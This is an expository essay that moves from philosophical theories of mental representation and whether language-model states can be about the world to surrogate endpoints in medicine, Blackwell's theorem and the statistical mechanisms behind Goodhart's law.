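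Fodor proposed that some causal links depend on others. A horse on a dark night may cause someone to think "cow", but only because cows cause that thought. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but cows could still cause it if horses did not. On his proposal, this one-way dependence is why the thought is about cows.

Fodor's condition works less well for the frog. Flies and pellets both trigger the snap because they are small, dark and moving, so neither link depends on the other. Both depend on the link between the state and small, dark, moving things. By Fodor's condition, the state is therefore about small, dark, moving things, and a frog that snaps at a pellet still hasn't made a mistake.

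### What past selection favoured

Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. This is a form of teleosemantics, a family of theories in which content depends on function. On most versions, a thing's function is what past selection favoured it for doing. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating flies and sometimes fail to do so.

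Dretske saw a difficulty with the idea that a state's function determines what it represents. Some ocean bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen, and contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. If the function of their internal magnets is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the magnets have misrepresented where it is. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly, and they helped the bacteria survive by indicating the field.

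Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about what a frog's internal state represents when the frog snaps at a pellet. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state, which she calls its consumers. The mechanisms that catch and digest prey benefit the frog only when it swallows food, so on her account the state represents food and misrepresents the pellet. Neander looks at the visual system that produces the state. Its job is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so on her account the state represents one of those, and the frog has perceived the pellet accurately but eaten something useless. Both appeal to the same history, in which frogs that snapped at small, dark, moving things left more offspring because most of those things were food.

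Philosophers call this the *indeterminacy problem*. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts can't solve it and offers a version of teleosemantics that he thinks can. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan holds that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as those we assume mental representations have.

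Some imprecision is probably harmless. A frog can't tell food from other small, dark, moving things, so it would be odd if its internal state distinguished them as sharply as our words do. Selection also rules out many candidate targets, such as pellets specifically, since catching pellets never helped a frog. But theorists brought in function to explain error, and function doesn't settle whether the frog has made an error.

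A further objection to classical teleosemantics is that it makes content depend on history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact physical duplicate of him. On the classical view, this "Swampman" has no thoughts about anything, because nothing in him has a history of selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes how Nicholas Shea's version loosens the tie to evolution by allowing a history of successful use to give a state its function too. Swampman would then begin without representations but could acquire them, as could a machine.

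### Structure that a system uses

The groove in Ramsey's car suggests a different answer, that a state could represent something by sharing its structure. Because Newman's objection shows that structure alone fits far too many things, structural theorists add that the system must use the match. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argue that the match has to help cause the system's success. If somebody gradually bent the groove out of shape, the car would hit the walls more often.

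Shea's main example is a set of cells in the rat hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular place in a maze, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When the rat pauses, the cells can fire in a sequence that corresponds to a possible route. Shea thinks the pattern of activation represents the layout of the maze because later processes respond to that pattern when the rat chooses a route, and because distances between places affect whether the route is a good one. The cells' physical arrangement in the rat's skull must also correspond to something under some mapping, but it doesn't represent that thing unless the rat's brain uses the correspondence.

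The frog has some structure of this kind too. Neighbouring points on its retina connect to neighbouring points in its midbrain, and the place where the midbrain is active determines where the frog strikes. When Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees in the 1940s, the frogs struck downwards at flies above them and never learned to correct this. A structural theory explains the error well, since the frog's state has put the fly in the wrong place, but the structure only concerns location. The location is the same whether the state represents food or a small dark moving thing, so the structure doesn't determine whether a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong.

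Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, objects more generally that some receptors satisfy even the most demanding account of what structural representations do. In a thermostat, for example, higher columns of mercury correspond to higher temperatures, the height of the column controls the heating, and the heating works properly only as long as the height matches the temperature. If a thermostat is a mere relay, it is hard to see why a more complicated system with the same features should be anything else. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, also doubts that the notion of structural representation can do what its defenders want, however they interpret it.

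Defenders can reply that a system must also be able to use the structure when its target is absent, as the rat does when it pauses to consider a route. The thermostat never does this. The condition is still quite easy to meet. Cornish mallow turns its leaves at night to face where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for several days without sunlight.

Under Ward's (2026) stricter condition, a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. If a fallen log blocks the squirrel's usual path, the squirrel can climb over or go round, and the same memory guides it either way. The frog's state leads mainly to a snap. This condition makes it easier to distinguish representations from relays, but it relies mostly on flexible use, and a state could be used flexibly without mirroring the structure of anything.

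### What a state is applied to

Robert Cummins argued in 1996 that theories of content often fail to distinguish a mental state's *target*, the thing it is applied to, from its *content*, what it represents that thing as. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the distinction with someone who sees a crumpled piece of paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The target of her mental state is the paper, and its content is cat. She has made an error because the paper doesn't fit that content.

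If we use only one relation for both target and content, we can't describe her error. If the state is simply about whatever caused it, it is about the paper and isn't false. If it is about cats, we still need to explain why the paper makes it wrong, since there are cats elsewhere. The frog's target is the pellet moving in front of it on both Millikan's account and Neander's. They disagree only about the content.

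According to the Encyclopedia, Cummins seems to let a state's function determine its target, so that structure only has to determine its content. Suppose someone moves a wall in the rat's maze overnight. The pattern in the hippocampus still matches yesterday's maze perfectly, but the rat's brain uses it to get around today's, so today's maze is the target and the pattern misrepresents it. This solves a problem that likeness could not, because an inaccurate state no longer has to be about whatever it matches. The account still relies on functions, which are sometimes indeterminate.

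Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment shows that what is inside the head doesn't always determine an internal state's target. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. In 1750, when nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth are in the same internal states. (Human bodies are largely water, so the two can't be perfect duplicates, but the thought experiment would also work with a metal that neither body contains.) Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. If somebody secretly took Oscar to Twin Earth and he called a glass of XYZ "water", he would be mistaken, though his double would be right.

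Causal and teleological theories can explain the difference, because different liquids have affected the two men and their ancestors. A purely structural theory can't, because the structures in their heads are the same. Some philosophers answer that the two men also share a "narrow" content that depends only on what is inside them. This is compatible with Putnam's conclusion as long as narrow content doesn't determine which liquid each man is thinking about. If Putnam is right, examining Oscar's brain alone could not reveal which liquid he is thinking about, and an engineer could not tell what a neural network's internal states refer to from a complete record of those states alone.

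### Can a language model's states be about more than language?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in older AI programs could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese.

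In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about vectors. They discuss an octopus that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined in 2020. The octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It has never come across a coconut, so it seems to mean nothing by "coconut", whatever the castaways think.

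Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that what matters is *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to a thing in the world instead of to other representations. Cameras and microphones wouldn't provide this by themselves. In their thought experiment, an implant records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would associate "dog" with the sight of dogs and the sound of barking, but it would still have only the recordings.

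The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes from teleosemantics two conditions for an internal state to have a target. The state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The authors think text-only models can meet both conditions.

One argument that language models meet the causal condition is that people write text partly in response to the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have learned about it from other people. On this view, a language model is also causally connected to uranium through what people have written about it.

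The condition about selection is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task about text. The main argument that models can meet it concerns fine-tuning, a later stage of training that often uses people's ratings of the model's answers. If raters reward true answers, training will tend to preserve states that help the model answer truly, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A more tentative suggestion is that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because this helps it predict the next move.

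Fine-tuning raises the same problem as the frog. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If their beliefs are mostly correct, states that track the facts and states that track the raters' opinions will earn nearly the same rewards. The history of selection then doesn't clearly show which of the two a state is supposed to track, and when the raters share a false belief, it is unclear whether a model that repeats it has made an error. Fine-tuning is a reason to think that some of a model's states have a function beyond predicting text, but we can't tell from it exactly what that function is.

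Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post about their paper, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a state has a minimal sort of content, since they claim only that models can have grounded states, not that models have minds or understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. One gain is that a model's answer can be false rather than meaningless.

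Jacqueline Harding's 2023 criteria set out what an internal state has to do to represent something. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises the three criteria as information, use and misrepresentation. If a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are", each criterion suggests a test for whether a pattern of activity represents the subject as plural.

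- *Information.* The pattern must carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can check this with a probe, a separate classifier that they train to predict the number of the subject from the activity.
- *Use.* The model must use that information to choose the verb. If researchers remove it, the model should choose worse.
- *Misrepresentation.* It must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. If researchers change it to the one that normally goes with singular subjects, the model should write "is", although "keys" is still plural.

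A probe could succeed with information that the model never uses, so the criterion of use separates a representation from a mere correlation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to particular tasks, which makes it harder to explain what a model does across many of them. The paper also drops the criterion of misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. But without some possibility of error, the disjunction problem comes back. Harding's example also concerns a property of the sentence, so a state could pass all three tests and be about the word "keys" without being about keys.

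Structural theories have the same gap. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between a model's states and the world isn't enough, and that the model must exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task. If all its tasks are about text, the match with the world may not explain its success. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that if language models can refer at all, they will do so through the relations among their representations. That is compatible with the selection account, which needs such relations to carry information but adds a reason why they are about one thing and not another.

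Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the approach altogether. He regards grounding as something living things achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them. On his view, simple organisms do this without representational content, and language coordinates with living things' connection to the world but doesn't create it. A longer causal chain or a better set of ratings would therefore not give a language model what he thinks it lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium example is some evidence against such a strict requirement, since people can refer to things they have never encountered. But Cojocariu can answer that those people have encountered many other things, while a text-only model has encountered none. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call the model's complete dependence on others a substantial difference from the biological case.

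Newer systems depend less on other people's descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots and learn from combinations of images, language, bodily positions and movements. They argue that training preserves some of these models' states because those states help the robot change the world in a certain way. A robot succeeds at lifting a cup only if the cup leaves the table, whatever a rater believes. Even then, the robot's states may not be about cups as we think of them, because they suggest that such systems could track features that matter for control but don't correspond to any human concept.

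## When can a proxy replace its target without loss?

Even if a robot's internal state really is about the cup on the table, it may carry information about where the cup is but not how full it is. That is enough for pointing at the cup, but not for carrying it across the room without spilling. Statisticians have worked out exact conditions under which a stand-in leaves out nothing that matters.

### Sufficiency for a question

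Someone tosses a coin a hundred times to find out how biased it is. Let θ be the bias, X the full record of the tosses in order, and S the number of heads. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. If the tosses are independent and the bias never changes, then

P(θ | S, X) = P(θ | S).

The number of heads in a series of coin tosses can replace the full record when estimating the coin's bias, because once the count is known, the order of the results adds no information about the bias.

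The number of heads can replace the full record of tosses for somebody estimating a single coin's bias, but not for somebody who suspects that the tosser switched coins halfway through. Fifty heads followed by fifty tails would be strong evidence of a switch, yet the count would be the same if the heads and tails were mixed.

### Blackwell's theorem

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about when one source of information can replace another for every question. In the theorem, a source is a list of how probable each signal is in each state of the world. For example, medical test A comes back positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't, while for test B the figures are 70% and 30%.

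A doctor who has only test A can imitate test B by randomly reversing each result with probability 0.25. A sick patient then gets a positive result with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and a healthy one with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3, the same rates as B. She can therefore do anything with A that she could have done with B, though in practice she would have no reason to add the noise.

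Statisticians call B a *garbling* of A. In symbols, for every state θ,

P_B(y | θ) = Σₓ G(y | x) P_A(x | θ),

where x is a signal from A, y is a signal from B, and G(y | x) is the probability of replacing x with y. For each x, these probabilities add up to one. They can't depend on θ, because the doctor doesn't know whether the patient is sick. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) writes the same condition with matrices, as E′ = GE.

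Blackwell's theorem, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets it out, is that three conditions are equivalent:

- B is a garbling of A.
- Every decision strategy that someone could carry out with B, she could also carry out with A.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker expects to do at least as well with A as with B, whatever she believed beforehand and whatever losses she attaches to mistakes.

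The doctor's trick of reversing results shows why the first condition implies the others. The converse is harder. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves it by supposing that B is not a garbling of A, in which case B allows some strategy that A does not. The strategies that A allows form a convex set, so a plane separates them from that strategy. The plane's coefficients serve as the payoffs of a decision problem in which someone with B does strictly better than someone with A.

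The theorem leaves many pairs of sources unranked. For example, test C comes back positive for half of sick people and no healthy ones, and neither A nor C is a garbling of the other. If the treatment would kill a healthy person, a doctor should prefer C. But if half of her patients are sick and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should prefer A, which leads to 10 mistakes per hundred patients, compared with 25 for C. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that the amount of information is not all that matters, because some of it may be irrelevant to the decision.

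We can apply the theorem to a proxy and its target by treating direct sight of the target as a source. The proxy can replace direct sight in every decision only if direct sight is a garbling of the proxy. Because direct sight contains no noise, this requires every reading of the proxy to identify the exact state of the target. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high meets this condition, but an exam score does not. Most proxies can be perfect substitutes only for particular decisions.

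Blackwell's theorem also takes the probabilities as given. It covers someone who reads a proxy, but not someone whose actions change the relationship between the proxy and the target, or who selects the cases with the best scores, since selection alone can weaken that relationship. Doctors do intervene, and researchers have tested proxies most thoroughly in medicine.

### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's criterion

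A trial that waits for patients to die or have heart attacks may need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Robert Temple, quoted in Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), defines a *surrogate endpoint* as a laboratory measurement or physical sign used as a substitute for an endpoint that directly measures how a patient "feels, functions or survives".

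Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter use of the word. On his definition, a measurement is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. His criterion for this is usually written

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

T is the true outcome, such as whether the patient dies during the trial. S is the surrogate, such as whether she has an arrhythmia, and Z is the treatment she received. Once we know the surrogate, learning which treatment she received must not change the probability that she dies. The equation has the same form as the one for the coin, with the treatment in place of the order of the tosses. Prentice stated the condition for rates over time, so that at each moment patients with the same surrogate history must be dying at the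 same rate in every treatment arm. He also required that the surrogate predict the outcome to some degree.

The criterion works because it forces the whole effect of the treatment to go through the surrogate:

P(T | Z) = Σₛ P(T | S = s, Z) P(S = s | Z) = Σₛ P(T | S = s) P(S = s | Z).

The first equality is true of any measurement. The second uses the criterion, which leaves the treatment only in P(S = s | Z), the distribution of the surrogate. So a drug that doesn't change the surrogate can't change the number of deaths. A drug that does change the surrogate will usually change the number of deaths too, but if the surrogate has more than two values, the drug's effects on them may cancel out. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criterion and definition are equivalent only for binary endpoints.

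Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol.

He also showed how hard the criterion is to meet. Suppose researchers want to judge breast cancer screening by the number of women who develop advanced cancer, instead of waiting for deaths. Screened and unscreened women must then die of breast cancer at the same rate, both among those without an "advanced" diagnosis and among those with one. The first condition requires the category to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The second requires it to be narrow, because screening may catch some of the tumours in a broad category earlier and make them more curable.

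### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, a form of ventricular arrhythmia. According to Fleming and DeMets, ventricular arrhythmia is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, particularly sudden death. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed it effectively, so cardiologists expected them to save lives. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States came to take these drugs before any trial had tested whether they did.

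The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six of these extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to find one that worked. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), this suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only those patients went on to the main trial, in which the investigators randomly assigned each to an effective drug or a placebo. The main trial was double-blind, according to the trial record on Veeva, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

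The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989 because too many patients on the drugs were dying. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) gives the final count of deaths after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
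| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. The trial had admitted only patients whose arrhythmia the drugs could suppress, so its design favored the surrogate. Even deaths from arrhythmia were more than twice as common on the drugs, so suppressing the extra beats had not prevented fatal arrhythmias. The investigators could not explain the excess. They continued testing moricizine until 1991, when they stopped that part too because of excess deaths.

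Fleming and DeMets concluded that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". The extra heartbeats predicted death in patients who had not been treated for them, but this didn't show whether removing the beats would prevent deaths, which is what doctors needed to know.

### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007), Chen, Geng and Jia coined the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for patients, but the treatment harms them overall.

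A drug cuts the share of patients with arrhythmia from 40% to 20%. On placebo, 10% of patients with arrhythmia die and 5% of those without it. The drug also has a toxic effect that adds four percentage points to everyone's risk. For every 1,000 patients in each arm, we get:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with arrhythmia | 400 | 200 |
| Their risk of death | 10% | 14% |
| Their deaths | 40 | 28 |
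| Patients without arrhythmia | 600 | 800 |
| Their risk of death | 5% | 9% |
| Their deaths | 30 | 72 |
| All deaths | 70 | 100 |

A researcher who forecast the drug's effect from the placebo arm would expect 60 deaths, because the drug lowers 200 patients' risk of death from 10% to 5%. That reduction prevents ten deaths, but the drug's toxic effect causes forty. She couldn't have detected the toxic effect by studying the correlation between arrhythmia and death more closely, because arrhythmia adds five percentage points to the risk of death in both arms.

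Prentice's criterion fails here because P(T | S, Z) depends on the treatment, Z. The risk of death for patients with arrhythmia is 10% on placebo and 14% on the drug, and for patients without it 5% and 9%. Pooling the two arms gives a P(T | S) of about 11.3% with arrhythmia and 7.3% without, and neither figure matches the risk in either arm. The criterion would hold only if the four-point difference between arms were zero.

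A direct effect of this kind is one of three possible causes of the paradox. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, showed that at least one of the three must be present whenever the paradox occurs.

A surrogate can also mislead because of confounding, where something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose severe infections cause both high fever and death, while fever helps patients recover. Fever would then predict death, but a drug that only lowered fever would kill people.

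The remaining way a surrogate can mislead is through a failure of transitivity, in which the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients but not in those for whom a change in it matters most. In a hypothetical trial, a patient's risk of death depends only on her blood pressure, and is 2% at 130, 4% at 150 and 20% at 190. On placebo, all 1,000 patients are at 150 and 40 die. The drug lowers 800 of them to 130 but raises the other 200 to 190. Average blood pressure falls from 150 to 142, but deaths rise from 40 to 56.

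This last case fully meets Prentice's criterion, because only blood pressure affects the risk. Someone with all 1,000 readings and the three risks could have predicted the 56 deaths. The average reading stands in for those readings, but it doesn't show that 200 patients got worse. Chen and colleagues found more generally that surrogates can meet several published criteria and still produce the paradox.

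### How well do current surrogates predict outcomes?

Showing that patients with better readings on a surrogate live longer is not enough to establish that the surrogate is valid. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) explains that a surrogate can predict survival even when the changes a treatment causes in it do not. One reason is that a treatment's toxicity may increase along with the benefit it brings through the surrogate. Researchers usually test a surrogate by comparing treatments' effects on it with their effects on survival across many trials. They often report the result as R², the share of the variation in one effect that the other accounts for.

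How closely a proxy tracks its target can differ widely even within one disease. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reports a median R² of 0.92 between disease-free survival and overall survival in earlier-stage colon cancer. In metastatic colorectal cancer, the median R² with overall survival was 0.55 for progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and 0.33 for response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount).

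Regulators have nevertheless come to rely more on response rate. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a study of 385 US approvals of cancer drugs for adults. The share of approvals with response rate as the main endpoint rose from 10% in 2006–2010 to 42.6% in 2021–2025, while the share that used overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7%.

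In many cases, nobody has shown how good the surrogate is. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) examined cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for. The appraisals used 37 possible surrogates and reported a measure of association with the final outcome for only six. For 22 of the 37 markers that the US Food and Drug Administration may accept in drug trials for chronic diseases other than cancer, researchers at Emory University found no published meta-analysis linking the marker to any clinical outcome.

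*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) cites a review in which only 14% of cancer drug approvals based on surrogates later showed an improvement in overall survival. The other 86% may still include useful drugs, since a trial can miss a gain in survival if it has too few deaths to detect one, and a drug may improve a patient's life without extending it. In simulations of cancer screening trials, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) found that trials detected an effect on advanced cancer 76% of the time and an effect on cancer deaths only 37% of the time. Trials will therefore often detect a benefit on a good surrogate but not on deaths. Still, patients who want to live longer usually can't learn from the evidence whether a drug approved on a surrogate will help them do so.

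### The case for imperfect surrogates

*Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement* (2026) gives the main reasons for using surrogates anyway. Surrogates provide answers sooner and make trials possible for rare diseases. When a disease is deadly, it may also be wrong to make patients wait for long-term results.

AIDS is the standard example. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) describes how regulators approved the first antiviral drugs for it on evidence that they raised the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. Fleming and DeMets point to several later trials in which CD4 counts did not capture the drugs' effect on illness and death. The approvals may still have been justified, because a weak surrogate may be enough reason to give a drug to people who would otherwise soon die, even if it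 may be a poor basis for giving one to healthy people for decades.

According to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (2026), the FDA requires a surrogate to be "known" to predict clinical benefit for full approval, but only "reasonably likely" to do so for accelerated approval. Accelerated approval also requires the company to run further trials to confirm the benefit. The lower standard seems sensible as long as the company runs those trials. But the study that Al-Faruque reports found that most approvals based on surrogates in recent years were full approvals, which carry no such requirement. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* notes that using surrogates may also save less time than people assume.

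Fleming and DeMets would use surrogates mainly to decide which drugs deserve a large trial. That decision is less demanding than approval, since a mistake means a wasted trial or a missed drug rather than thousands of prescriptions. They accept surrogates in final trials only in rare cases where they have already been rigorously validated. Even then, a new drug can fail in a new way. For example, across 50 trials of diets and drugs, average cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but other deaths rose by 24%, and total deaths did not fall. In a later trial, simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

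### Targets that nobody can observe

Medical researchers can eventually check a surrogate for survival by counting deaths. Anxiety, intelligence and knowledge of chemistry are what psychologists call *constructs*, which they infer from answers and behaviour and which no further observation would reveal directly. Without true values for T, nobody can calculate P(T | S, Z).

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to evaluate tests of constructs such as anxiety. A construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check whether the test scores match them. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, scores should be higher just before an operation than a month after it, and higher among people who seek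 treatment for panic attacks than among their neighbours. In 1959 Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske added that scores should not correlate too closely with measures of other things. An anxiety questionnaire that mostly tracks reading ability is a bad one, even if its scores match the other predictions.

Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of the theory. A successful prediction is also ambiguous, because a rival construct may predict the same thing. For example, the questionnaire might measure how willing people are to admit to anxiety, and people who seek treatment are probably more willing.

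The two constructs may go together for years and then separate when somebody intervenes. Suppose a course of therapy teaches patients to complain less and leaves them as anxious as before. Their scores fall, much as the extra heartbeats did on encainide, but there are no deaths to expose the mistake. To rule this out, researchers would need to know that

P(S | T, Z) = P(S | T),

so that two equally anxious people have the same chance of each score whether or not they had the therapy. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*. It is close to a mirror image of Prentice's criterion, with the score and the target exchanged.

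Since nobody can observe T, researchers can check the condition only indirectly, by comparing questions within the test. If therapy lowers the answers to one question much more than the answers to the others, something besides anxiety has probably affected that question. But if it lowers all the answers together, researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether the patients have become calmer or only more reticent.

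## Why does selecting for a high score weaken the link to the target?

Suppose ten applicants know the same amount of chemistry and take an exam whose random errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 marks. An admissions officer who picks the highest score should expect it to be nearly 8 marks too high, because she has picked the luckiest applicant. Her selection causes this overestimate, without any cheating or any change in the exam's accuracy.

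Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) takes the idea from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler and combines it with Goodhart's law to get "Goodhart's curse", the claim that optimising a measure implicitly maximises its divergence from the target. That claim overstates the problem, because when applicants differ in what they know, picking the highest score favours knowledge as well as luck, and we can work out how much it favours each.

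### Luck and merit

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which selecting on a proxy can break its statistical link to a goal. They call the admissions officer's problem *regressional*. It needs only a noisy proxy and someone who selects high values of it.

Let M be an item's score, G its true value and E the error, so that M = G + E. Suppose G and E are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. For normal variables, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line through zero whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because G and E are independent, that covariance is just var(G), and the variance of M is var(G) + var(E). Writing E[G | M = m] for the expected true value of an item that scores m, we get

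E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)).

If the true values and the errors have equal variances, an item that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the error variance is three times the true-value variance, the expected true value is 1 and the expected error is 3.

Selection also lowers the correlation between score and true value among the selected items. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all items but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores. Those scores are nearly the same, so they are little help in telling which items are better. But the average true value in the top 1% is still about 1.9 standard deviations above the average for all items, so the low correlation doesn't show that selecting them was a mistake.

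Choosing the highest score can still be the best choice. The expected true value rises with m, so an officer who takes the top scorer should expect a true value below the score by the amount the formula gives, but she would do worse on average with anyone else. The highest score may not be the best choice if some scores are more reliable than others. An item that scores 4 on the noisier test above has an expected true value of 1, while one that scores 3 on the better test has an expected true value of 1.5, so the item with the lower score is the better choice.

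Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, would call the officer's disappointment a Goodhart failure only if she learned from it that she should have chosen differently. He attributes all such failures to mistakes about what causes what, the form of those effects, or how the random part is distributed. Manheim and Garrabrant count the gap between score and true value as a Goodhart effect even when she has made no mistake, because any inexact measure produces it. Under either definition, the remedy for this kind of error is to discount the scores rather than stop using them.

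### Extreme values, interventions and opponents

In Manheim and Garrabrant's *extremal* mechanism, selecting for high scores leads to cases outside the range in which the relationship between score and target was observed, and the relationship may be different there. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Someone who has learned from ordinary storms how much damage to expect at each reading will underestimate the damage at the highest readings. The same problem arises when a curved relationship looks straight over the short range that has been measured. Discounting the score by a fixed proportion does not help, because the error isn't random.

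The *causal* mechanism requires somebody to intervene. Using a map of wind speeds to pick a windy site for one windmill doesn't change the wind, but filling the area with windmills slows the wind enough to make the map wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where somebody changes the measure directly, such as a teacher who alters the marks, or changes something between the goal and the measure. Encainide did something similar when it suppressed patients' extra heartbeats without making them safer.

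*Adversarial* effects come from other people with their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, so there were more cobras than before. Opponents can also do harm just by selecting before the officer does. If a private school enters only the pupils who happened to do best on a practice paper very like the exam, the officer will see unusually many applicants whose scores overstate what they know.

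These mechanisms often occur together. Noise is the only one that affects every imperfect measure. Whether it is as harmless as it was for the admissions officer depends on how often very large errors occur.

### When the error has a heavy tail

Suppose 100,000 pupils sit an exam with a maximum mark of 99. The clerk who enters the marks makes only ten mistakes, each time typing a stray 1 in front of a two-digit mark, so that 47 becomes 147. A college that admits the top thousand pupils on the list will get at least 990 who really did score well. A college that admits only the top ten will do worse, because it will get the ten pupils whose marks were mistyped, and they will be ordinary on average.

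Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are an example. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is extremely large, it is usually because one of them is extremely large. So if a score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and errors have a much heavier tail than true values, an extremely high score is usually due mostly to a large error.

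In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens for several pairs of distributions as someone selects a smaller and smaller fraction of the top scores. In every row except the last, they assume the error is independent of the true value.

| True value | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation among top scorers fades to zero, very slowly |
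| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The average true value rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The average true value rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation among top scorers approaches 1 |
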